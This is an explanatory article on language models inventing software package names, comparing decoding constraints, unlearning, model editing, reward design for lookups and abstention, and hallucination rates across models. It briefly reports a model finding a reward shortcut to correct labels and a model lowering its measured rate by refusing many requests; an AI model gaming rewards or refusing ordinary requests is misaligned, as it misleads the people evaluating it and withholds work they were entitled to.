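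The same principle applies to types as well as names. A type checker can report the faulty call `tables.head()` after the model has written it. As soon as the model writes `tables.`, a program that tracks types during generation can block the tokens that would spell `head`. This is harder than following a list of names because the program has to determine whether any continuation of a half-written expression could still have the right type.

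*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for TypeScript, which reduced compile errors by more than half. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Agrawal and colleagues (2023), who analyzed the whole project to keep models from calling functions that weren't available in it. Like type checkers, these methods help little with packages that don't declare their types.

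### What a constraint can't do

Constrained decoding requires control over the choice of every token, which someone running an open model has. A customer who receives only finished text from a vendor must either rely on the vendor to build in the constraint or check the names afterwards.

The list of names also goes out of date. At PyPI's 2025 growth rate, a month-old list would lack roughly 10,000 real packages. A lookup with an old list would raise false alarms for them, which a user could investigate, whereas a constraint would prevent the model from naming them at all. Liu and colleagues recommend refreshing the list regularly, but a fresh list also includes any invented names that attackers have since registered.

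PackMonitor addresses only one way a package can enter a project. Its evaluation covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers. Projects often list their packages in a separate file, such as `requirements.txt`, and an agent may write that file without writing an install command. The model can still import an invented package in its code.

The most serious problem is a real package that is wrong for the task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends `google-protobuf` for Protocol Buffers, Google's data format. That name was not on PyPI's list, and the correct one is `protobuf`. But by the time the constraint takes effect, the model may already have written `google-`, which begins many real package names. It can't go back, so it has to complete one of those names, and the resulting package would have nothing to do with the request.

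A lookup after the fact would have handled this case better, because it would have reported `google-protobuf` as absent, and the model or the user could then have searched for the right name. An invented name is a sign that the model lacks the answer, and a constraint removes that sign. A developer could recover some of that information by logging each time the constraint blocks the model's first choice and checking those cases more closely. Liu and colleagues measured whether the recommended packages existed, not whether they suited the task, so their results don't show how often the constraint produced a wrong package.

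### Seven defences compared

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences on eight open models with one to eight billion parameters. The researchers wrote 1,000 requests for each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust), basing each request on the description of a popular package, and asked the models to recommend packages. They checked the recommended names against the registries and, unlike some earlier studies, against the standard libraries too.

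A second experiment replaced the requests with instructions to install and use a nonexistent package. The table gives the share of invented names, averaged over the 32 combinations of model and language.

| Method | How it works | Ordinary requests | Requests with a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Picks tokens at random according to their probabilities | 30% | 73% |
| Greedy decoding | Always picks the most probable token | 26% | 75% |
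| Nudging | Lets another model pick the token when the first is unsure | 27% | 74% |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that the model rates more highly than a weaker model does | 30% | 75% |
| DoLa | Favours tokens that gain probability between the model's early and late stages of computation | 38% | 85% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | Applies DoLa's comparison only at some tokens | 34% | 81% |
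| Self-Refine | Has the model review and revise its own list | 26% | 60% |
| Retrieval | Adds matching registry entries to the prompt | 18% | 59% |

Five of these methods, from greedy decoding to active layer-contrastive decoding, only change how the software picks the next token. They don't consult a list of real packages, so their poor results are no evidence against a constraint like PackMonitor, which the comparison did not include.

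Retrieval had the lowest average rate on ordinary requests. In the full results, it beat the undefended model in 24 of the 32 settings and was the best method in 19, although the paper's abstract says it reduced the rate in 18. It reduced the average from 35% to 12% in Ruby and from 38% to 13% in Rust. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models and the average from 23% to 36%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with the index of JavaScript packages or with the search settings. Retrieval that works for one registry can fail on another, so a developer would have to test it on each.

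A low rate of invented names doesn't make the recommendations useful. A model could reach zero by recommending nothing, or by answering every request with pandas. Djire and colleagues therefore devised a usefulness score. For each request they put together a reference set, made up of the package on which they had based the request and the packages with the most similar descriptions. They then calculated:

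```
precision = recommended packages in the set / all recommended packages
recall    = recommended packages in the set / all packages in the set
score     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If the set contains five packages and two of the model's four recommendations are in it, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and the score is 0.44. Invented and irrelevant names reduce precision, very short lists reduce recall, and an empty list scores zero.

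The scores were low, averaging 15.5 out of 100 when the set contained only the original package and 4.3 when it contained ten. Much of that drop comes from the method, because a model that names two or three packages can't cover a set of ten. A suitable package also earns no credit if its description uses different words. The score is better for comparing defences than for judging how useful any of them is.

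In that comparison, greedy decoding had the highest score for every version of the reference set, and it also slightly reduced the share of invented names. Self-Refine came second. The comparison did not include retrieval, the method that best avoided invented names, so it is unclear whether retrieval also recommended the right packages. Some other methods had side effects when the models wrote whole programs. With nudging, for instance, 29% of one model's Rust programs contained syntax errors.

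Requests that contained a false package name were much harder. The researchers used names that language models had previously invented and confirmed that the Python and JavaScript registries didn't contain them, so a model that followed the request recommended a package that didn't exist. The share of Gemma 3 4B's JavaScript recommendations that were for nonexistent packages rose from 15% on ordinary requests to 89% on these.

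Methods that only change how the model picks tokens offered little protection, because a name in the prompt makes its own tokens more probable. Retrieval and Self-Refine did better, and one or the other had the lowest rate of invented packages in 29 of the 32 settings. Retrieval tended to work best for the weaker models and Self-Refine for the stronger ones. In the best case, retrieval reduced Gemma 3 4B's rate in Python from 77% to 11%. On average, though, more than half of the packages recommended with either method were still invented.

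If a user asks to install a package that does not exist, PackMonitor would keep the false name out of the install command, but the model would then have to complete the command with a package the user never asked for. The correct answer is that the package does not exist, which the model cannot give by choosing from a list of permitted names.

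## The case for training the model to check or abstain

When a user asks for a package that doesn't exist, the right reply has to come from the model itself, and training is the most direct way to get it.

The broader argument for training is that outside checks, such as a filter on finished code, don't change how often the model invents names. A filter has to run on every answer, and after a rejection the model may invent another name. It also protects only the people who use it, whereas a better-trained model protects anyone who copies a command from a chat window. Ideally, such a model would stop inventing names, look up whatever it is unsure of, and say so when it can't find an answer.

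### Unlearning invented names

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained two open coding models to stop inventing Python packages. Their method, Adaptive Unlearning, needs no examples written by people. The model's own answers serve as training data, and PyPI's list of names supplies the labels. They started with 20 programming requests that had drawn both real and invented names from the models, and then ran a loop:

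```
1. SAMPLE   The current model answers each request, then lists the
            packages involved.
2. LABEL    A program looks up every name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. MASK     The program marks each token:
              1 = part of a real package name       -> reinforce
              2 = part of an invented package name  -> suppress
              0 = anything else                     -> hold steady
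4. TRAIN    The model trains on the marked answers several times over.
5. REWORD   Once a request stops producing invented names, or after five
            rounds, the model rephrases it. Then back to step 1.
```

The mask matters because real and invented names often occur in the same answer. One request asked for a web framework that supports two Python standards, WSGI and ASGI. The model initially favoured `wsgi` and `asgi`, which the PyPI check labelled as invented. During training their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose to near certainty. (Python already includes a `wsgiref` module, so nobody needs to install it.)

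Training works by lowering a number called the loss. For real names, Adaptive Unlearning uses the standard loss for language models, cross-entropy:

```
L_keep = - sum of log P(token | all earlier tokens), over tokens marked 1
```

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and one at 0.1 adds 2.3, so lowering the loss makes real names more probable. For invented names the method uses negative preference optimisation, which compares the model's current probability for a name with the original model's:

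```
L_drop = - log s( -b × log( P_now(name) / P_original(name) ) )
       = log( 1 + ( P_now(name) / P_original(name) )^b )

where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x)), and b sets the strength
```

With *b* = 1, this loss starts at 0.69. It falls to 0.10 once the name is a tenth as probable as before, and then levels off near zero. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, has no such floor, so it keeps pushing the probability down and can damage the model until it writes gibberish.

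The total loss is 1.00 × `L_keep` + 1.25 × `L_drop` + 1.00 × `L_rest`, where `L_rest` applies the cross-entropy formula to the tokens marked 0. With an early version that left out those tokens, the model became much worse at coding, and some of its answers never ended.

The table gives the share of package names that were invented and the average score on four coding benchmarks. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters and the larger one 16 billion.

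| Model | Training | Invented names | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | None | 21.2% | 67.0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 |
| | Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 16B | None | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| | Gradient ascent | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| | Adaptive Unlearning | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Adaptive Unlearning reduced invented names by 88% in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one. The smaller model's coding average rose slightly, although one of its four scores fell by 3 points. The larger model lost 4.2 points on average and nearly 8 on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Spracklen and colleagues suspect this is because the larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, but they didn't test that explanation. Gradient ascent removed fewer invented names but left both coding averages almost unchanged, so the choice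 between the methods is less clear for the larger model.

The 88% figure comes from 40 unseen requests that ChatGPT produced by rewording the 20 training requests. It shows that the training carries over to new wordings, but not that it carries over to new tasks. The rewording step seems to help the model handle new wordings. With six rewordings per request, the 7B model invented 3.9% of names, compared with more than 10% without any.

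Training also affected more than package names. Spracklen and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far it had moved the 7B model's probabilities from the original's. The shift was 1.42 for questions about packages and only 0.08 for ordinary code, but 0.99 for general instructions. Because the labels come from the registry, training would also reinforce an invented name that an attacker had already registered.

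### Editing a small part of the model

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes BOUND, which changes far less of the model than Adaptive Unlearning, which adjusts every parameter. A language model's parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. BOUND estimates how strongly each matrix affects the model's preference for invented names over real ones, then trains a small add-on for each of the five most influential. As in Adaptive Unlearning, the loss has separate terms for reinforcing real names, suppressing invented ones and preserving other behaviour. Finding the matrices and training the add-ons took under two minutes on average, and the add-ons occupy 731 kilobytes.

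They edited three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 requests at a time. For every training and test request, the model had invented a package in more than half of its answers. Unlike the test of Adaptive Unlearning, this one included different tasks. It also checked whether the edit carried over to install commands and code. The table shows the share of invented names, averaged over the three models.

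| Output | Before editing | After editing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package recommendations, training requests | 44.6% | 9.0% | 80% |
| Package recommendations, new requests | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65% |
| Install commands, new requests | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34% |
| Imports in generated code, new requests | 26.2% | 22.8% | 13% |

The benefit shrinks as the output becomes less like the training examples, and it nearly disappears for imports. Part of this drop may come from the measurement, since the unedited model translated the imports into package names and could have invented some of those names. The pattern still matters for Adaptive Unlearning, because Spracklen and colleagues measured its success by asking the model to list packages, the kind of output for which BOUND worked best.

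Some rival methods scored well because the edited model had almost stopped naming packages. On Llama 3.1, ordinary fine-tuning and ROME, a method for rewriting individual facts in a model, both eliminated invented names from install commands. But neither edited model named a single real package in that test. Removing the term that reinforces real names causes a similar failure in BOUND, reducing the share of answers with at least one real package from 82% to 15%. The full version of BOUND changed most HumanEval scores by less than two points.

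Neither Adaptive Unlearning nor BOUND eliminates invented names. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to fine-tuning in general in PackMonitor. Spracklen and colleagues agree that their method doesn't replace a check on the output. Its main value is for users who have no such check. Unlearning some false names also doesn't teach a model to look anything up, which takes a different kind of training.

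### Rewarding the search for evidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For code, the scoring program can run tests and give a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) surveys the results of years of research on this approach.

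A widely used algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

```
advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation
```

If one attempt out of four passes, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get -0.58. If all four receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A reward for passing tests doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the code, so the model gets the same reward for guessing a function name correctly as for looking it up. To train a model to check before it asserts something, the reward has to depend on the model's evidence as well as its answer.

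He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, did this for factual claims. Their models could search a collection of texts up to three times. They then had to label a claim "support", "refute" or "not enough info" and list the passages that justified the label. The dataset contained the correct label and passages for each claim, so a program could compute the reward:

```
reward = label × validity + evidence + format

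label     2 if the label is correct, otherwise 0
validity  1    if the model listed every correct passage
          0.5  if it listed more than half of them
          0    otherwise
          (always 1 if the correct label is "not enough info")
evidence  passages on both lists / passages on either list
format    1 if the answer follows the required layout, otherwise 0
```

Suppose a claim is true and three passages prove it. If the model answers "support" and lists two of them plus an irrelevant one, it earns 2 × 0.5 for the label, 2/4 for the evidence and 1 for the format, for a total of 2.5 out of 4. A correct guess with no evidence earns 1.

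A 3-billion-parameter model originally got both the label and the evidence right in 19% of cases on FEVER, a set of claims not used in training. Training raised this to 49%, compared with 41% for GPT-4o and 26% for a model more than twice the size that didn't get this training. Imitating GPT-4o's worked examples had almost no effect. When He and colleagues removed the validity factor, one model's coverage of the evidence fell sharply partway through training, which suggests it had found a shortcut to the right labels.

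He and colleagues credit the training with making models more cautious, but the reward may explain some of the increase in caution, because "Not enough info" is the only label that can earn the full reward without evidence. On a set of scientific claims, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that label rose from 64% to 90%. Its accuracy on claims that the evidence supported or contradicted rose from about 2% to between 11% and 15%.

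A similar reward for packages seems feasible, since the registry lists the real names and the documentation contains the right passages. But little work published in 2026 seems to train code models to look up names or documentation, and none may train them to look up package names before writing them. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes ToolCoder, an earlier model trained to decide when to search for a function and which result to use. *CodeScout* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to search a project's own code. By the end of training, the larger of its two models relied mostly on two commands, one for searching and one for reading files.

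Rewarding a model for good lookups is harder than rewarding it for good code. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) trains models to explore unfamiliar functions by trying inputs, and notes that no test can verify whether a particular input was worth trying. It therefore uses a second model to score each attempt, using information available only during training.

Current agents don't reliably look things up without being asked. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) examined how agents use unfamiliar libraries. With minimal instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna never opened the library in 24% of trials, and in another 24% it only listed the files or printed the version number. With more detailed instructions, the share of trials in which the agent searched the library before writing any code rose from 44% to as much as 100%. A better prompt can therefore produce some of the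 behavior that training could teach.

### When a lookup is worth its cost

A model that looked up everything would be slow and expensive, so it needs a way to decide. Suppose the model recalls a package name that is right with probability *q*. A correct answer is worth 1, and a wrong one costs *L*. A lookup costs *c* and always detects a wrong name, in which case the model abstains, for a value of 0. On average, the model's options are worth:

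```
answer from memory   q - (1 - q) × L
look it up first     q - c
abstain              0
```

Looking up beats answering from memory when (1 − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*, meaning that the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the price of the lookup. With *L* = 10 and *c* = 0.1, the two are equal at *q* = 0.99:

| Chance that the name is right | Answer from memory | Look it up | Best choice |
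|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | -9.45 | -0.05 | Abstain |
| 0.50 | -4.50 | 0.40 | Look it up |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.85 | Look it up |
| 0.995 | 0.945 | 0.895 | Answer from memory |

To apply this rule, the model needs calibrated confidence, meaning that names it rates at 95% are right 95% of the time. If it rates a group of names at 99.5% when only 95% are right, it will skip the lookups and score 0.45 per name instead of 0.85, a loss of 0.40. If it rates names at 95% when 99.5% are right, it loses only 0.05 per name, so with these values the loss from overconfidence is eight times the loss from underconfidence.

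*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a similar rule on questions about obscure facts. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the confidence with data from earlier answers reduced the gap to 0.029, but adding the rescaled confidence to the prompt raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. In a simple puzzle where the prompt gave the true probabilities, the same model made the best choice in 94% of cases, up from 23% without them. The model could apply the rule when it had good probabilities, so the main difficulty is obtaining them.

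Confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A model that rates every name at 95%, and is right about 95% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which names to look up.

A model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether its code works. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) took 17 measures of confidence from four open code models and tested how well each separated programs that passed their tests from programs that failed. They scored each measure by how often it rated a failing program below a passing one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best measure for each model and benchmark scored only between 0.60 and 0.70. Rescaling brought the confidence levels closer to actual pass rates, but the result was hardly more informative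 than assigning every program the average pass rate. Confidence in package names could be more informative, because these were small models and it is harder to judge whether a whole program works than whether a package exists.

The models may contain better information than their stated confidence shows. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six models' internal activity just before they began to answer. It predicted whether the model would fail without a tool, scoring between 0.89 and 0.96 on the same scale. They then used the prediction to choose each answer's opening sentence, such as one saying that the question needs a tool, which cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The tasks were artificial, ranging from small sums to questions about invented people, so package names might be harder to classify. The result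 also weakens the case for retraining, because Sun and colleagues left the models unchanged.

Under this rule, the model mostly doesn't need to judge when to check package names, because checking a name against a local copy of the registry's list takes almost no time. If *c* is 0.001 instead of 0.1, a lookup is worthwhile unless the model's confidence is above 99.99%, so a program might as well check every name. Judging when to check matters more for slower work, such as reading documentation or running a large set of tests.

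### Charging for needless tool calls

Training that rewards only the final answer does not penalize tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that such training on mathematics problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The higher figure exceeded even a generous estimate of how many calls the problems required.

Developers can add the cost *c* to the reward by subtracting a penalty for each needless tool call, but they need a way to tell which calls are needless. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses GPT-5 Nano to judge whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. That judgement can be wrong, so the reward is no longer fully verifiable. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether, before it has learned when they help.

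A reward with the right penalties still may not teach the model to weigh them. Ding and colleagues trained a model to read data files whose layout it had to guess or test. Every test and every run of the code reduced the reward, by amounts that varied from task to task. Training raised the model's average reward, but the trained model always tested before running any code, even when running the code to find out the layout would have reduced the reward less. When the prompt included estimated probabilities for each layout, the trained model did adapt to the penalties, and its reward rose by a further 3.5%.

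### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a reward counts only correct answers, abstaining scores no better than answering wrongly, so a model does better to guess because the guess might be right. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with this kind of reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero. The paper's alternative reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, and models trained with it continued to abstain on some questions.

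The penalty determines how sure the model should be before it answers. Answering from memory beats abstaining when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). *TIAR* (2026) points out that with a penalty of 1, as in TruthRL, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is low for an install command, and a penalty of 10 raises it to 91%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable, which changes the threshold in a similar way.

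Models don't always learn to abstain at the intended threshold. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a small model kept answering when the penalty for wrong answers was low and abstained on at least 99% of problems when it was high. *KARL* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck always abstaining. When every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the attempts earn the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are all zero and learning stops.

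TIAR tries to avoid a fixed bar by adjusting the payment to the question. Abstaining earns 1 if all the model's attempts to answer failed and −1 if they all succeeded. Another option is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) discusses earlier work that rewards correct answers and also scores the stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If an answer is right with probability *q* and the model states *s*, the expected penalty is

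```
q × (1 - s)^2 + (1 - q) × s^2
```

which is lowest when *s* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which is the number that the lookup rule needs. A developer can then set the bar after training and choose a higher one for install commands than for suggestions in a chat.

Giving a model permission to abstain doesn't seem to be enough. Rathnasuriya and Yang told their code models to answer only if they were more than 95% sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". The models tended to write code anyway. One model was asked to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, and its program checked for a sum.

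Current frontier models do abstain, but not reliably when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight of them on multiple-choice science questions with an option to decline. When the correct answer was among the choices, decline rates ranged from 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) to 63% (ChatGPT Astra). Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average. Decline rates depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available.

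Training a model to search can also work against training it to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that access to search improved accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. Unlike an exact lookup, a search for a package that doesn't exist will usually return others with similar names or descriptions, and the model can base its answer on one of them.

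## Do stronger models stop inventing packages?

If models stopped inventing packages as they became more capable, developers could wait for the next model, and lookups, constraints and special training would matter much less.

There is good evidence that stronger models invent fewer packages. Krishna and colleagues compared 11 models in early 2025 and found that those with at least 70 billion parameters invented packages less often than smaller ones. Models with higher HumanEval scores also did better. Nemotron, NVIDIA's version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had the best result, inventing a package for only 0.22% of JavaScript requests. Djire and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of each of three models and found that the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

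Size alone can't explain this, because Meta's Llama 3.1 70B invented a package for 24.40% of the same JavaScript requests. NVIDIA's further training probably accounts for the difference, and other developers could train their models similarly.

Models also seem better at telling real package names from invented ones than their code suggests. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether particular Python packages existed, mixing real names with names the same model had invented. Three of the four answered correctly more than 75% of the time. A stronger model might use this ability while writing code.

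### Rates in 2024 and 2026

Spracklen and colleagues also provide the baseline for 2024. They gave 16 models programming requests in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 answers. Some requests came from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. A package's registry name doesn't always appear in the code that uses it, so the researchers also asked the models which packages each task required. They then checked the names against the package lists of PyPI and npm.

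On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.59%, and the lowest among open models was 13.63%.

Many of the invented names recurred. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker can predict the recurring names by asking the model the same questions as other users. Always picking the most probable token wouldn't remove these names, since they are probably the model's first choice for those requests.

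In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had that name when the model wrote it, and in the November version checked this against the live registries, using two methods on two different days. By this measure, each model invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the package names it mentioned.

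Open models have improved. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the study, invented 4.80% of its package names, about the same as the commercial models. But the lowest rate in 2026 is no better than the lowest in 2024. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest 2026 rate, inventing fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two studies aren't exactly comparable, because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines rather than asking the models for lists. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low. On the other hand, Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini weren't their developers' strongest models even in April, and Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning to save money. The flat trend among the strongest models tested is therefore weak evidence about today's best models.

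The difference between JavaScript and Python has reversed since 2024. Spracklen and colleagues found more invented names in JavaScript (21.3%) than in Python (15.8%), but in Churilov's study Python was worse for every model, by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming gives models more ways to build a plausible but wrong name. Some of the gap may also come from correct imports that were counted as inventions because their names differ from the registry names. A table of about 1,157 import names prevented this for imports such as `PIL`, but not for rarer mismatches.

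Even the lowest of these rates is far too high to justify skipping lookups. Under the earlier assumptions, skipping a lookup in a local list was worthwhile only if fewer than one name in 10,000 was wrong, and Haiku's rate is about one in 28.

### What the rates count

Studies of invented packages use two different rates:

```
rate per mention    = invented package names / all package names mentioned
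rate per generation = answers with an invented name / all answers
```

Suppose a model answers ten requests. Nine answers name one real package each, and the tenth names six packages, three of them invented. The rate of invention is 3 out of 15 (20%) per mention, but 1 out of 10 (10%) per generation. The per-mention rate is more useful for judging how far to trust a name, and the per-generation rate is more useful for estimating how many users will see an invented one.

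A model can lower its rate per generation by refusing to answer. If it refused half of all requests at random, this rate would halve, but the rate per mention would stay about the same. That matters for GPT-5.4-mini, which refused 31.51% of Churilov's requests. It has the highest rate per mention of the five models and the lowest rate per generation. The last column below divides the rate per generation by the share of requests that the model answered:

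| Model | Invented, per mention | Invented, per generation | Requests refused | Invented, per answered request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

With this correction, GPT-5.4-mini moves from first place to third. The correction is rough, because the model may have refused the requests on which it was most likely to invent something. Churilov also counts any response without usable code as a refusal, so the refusals presumably include some sensible answers to questions that didn't call for code.

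Krishna and colleagues' rates are per request, so they aren't comparable with the 5.2% and 21.7% from 2024. How the rate is calculated can make a large difference even for a single set of answers. On Djire and colleagues' requests for Rust packages, Qwen2.5 1.5B invented 63.1% of all the names it mentioned. When they averaged the rates for each request instead, the result was 39.8%, because the longest lists contained the most invented names.

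Studies can also count real names as invented, such as those of Python's standard library modules, which are not on PyPI. Djire and colleagues measured this error by scoring their results with and without accepting standard library names. With default settings, the average rate of invented names for Python was 24.7% when they accepted them and 32.3% when they didn't. The largest difference for any method was 9.4 percentage points, and no method differed by more than 2.5 points in Ruby.

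Churilov removed standard library names and found that none had been among the suspected inventions. Spracklen and colleagues describe comparing names only with the registries' lists, so they may have counted standard library names as inventions, which would make their rates for 2024 too high. If so, models have improved less since then than they appear to have.

Counting problems also make one of the more pessimistic studies hard to interpret. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,794 Rust tasks. They report that 22.23% of the packages (called crates in Rust) in the code did not exist. Model size made almost no difference in their tests. The rate was 20.41% for the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, with half a billion parameters, and 20.07% for the largest, with 32 billion.

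But 45% of these "invented crates" were real parts of Rust, such as `thread`, that the code had referred to without their full path. This is an ordinary coding error, and excluding it would reduce the rate to about 12%. Several of the ten most frequent names also look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as `thashset` for `HashSet`. The program that extracted the names may have misread tab characters as letters. If much of the count comes from such errors, it isn't surprising that the rate hardly changes with model size.

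### Names that every model invents

In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model, so an attacker would have had to register many names to reach users of several assistants. Most invented names still aren't common to all models, but those that are matter more because an attacker could reach users of every model by registering just one.

Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are about 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so an outsider can't register them. The registries may block others. An attacker who registered any of the rest could reach users of all five models with a single malicious package.

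Churilov proposes two reasons why models from four companies would invent the same package names. They train on similar text from the web, including tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name or by its import name. They also learn the same naming conventions and extend them too far. Just over half of the shared names are one character away from a real package. If this explanation is right, the next generation of models could invent many of the same names, unless developers train specifically against them. People had registered about 1% of all the invented names within roughly six months.

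### Impossible tasks and missing packages

In the cases so far, the models chose the package names themselves. Dasu and colleagues examined what happens when the user asks for something that can't exist. They wrote 270 such requests and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were theoretically impossible, such as getting an exact count of the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, compiler option or language feature that doesn't exist. A third group included misspelt names of real packages.

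Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note that explained why each request was impossible. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of 138 sampled responses. A model that warned the user but wrote the code anyway still counted as hallucinating.

Overall, the models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. In most of the remaining cases they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelt name. They weren't cautious in general, since they refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that did have a solution. The rates for the two main groups of requests diverge as the models get larger:

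| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The decline for nonexistent packages and features is also less certain, because a trend that weak could be due to chance (*p* = 0.059). The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have similar training but differ in size (20 billion and 120 billion parameters). The larger model hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% versus 30%) but no less on nonexistent packages and features (80% versus 79%).

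The difference makes sense given how much has been written about each case. Many textbooks and websites explain that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. A larger model learns such principles better and can apply them to new requests. But people rarely write that a particular package doesn't exist. The model has to infer this from not recognising the name, which is weak evidence unless it has memorised almost every real package.

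A rough calculation illustrates how weak. Suppose that 99% of the packages users ask for are real, that a model remembers a share *r* of the real ones, and that it never falsely remembers an invented one. When it doesn't recognise a name, the probability that the package doesn't exist is

```
0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 - r))
```

If the model remembers 90% of real packages, the probability that a package it doesn't recognize doesn't exist is only 9%, so it would usually be right to trust the user. At 99% the probability is 50%, and at 99.9% it is 91%. Going from 90% to 99% means learning most of the obscure packages, which rarely appear in training data, and the registry adds more of them every day. Real models also recognize invented names as familiar when the names follow the usual conventions. A registry lookup avoids these problems because the registry's list is complete.

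The results for misspelt names fit this explanation. A misspelling resembles a famous name, which gives the model a reason to be suspicious. The models hallucinated on only 14% of requests with misspelt names, compared with 94% of requests for nonexistent npm packages. In one of the npm requests, the user wanted to use a made-up package to load settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an install command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real.

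The wording of a request also affects how often models hallucinate. They hallucinated on 64% of requests for an internal documentation example, but on 43% of requests from a user who claimed to be learning the language. This is a concern for agents that work from a company's task list, because those tasks usually read like routine work.

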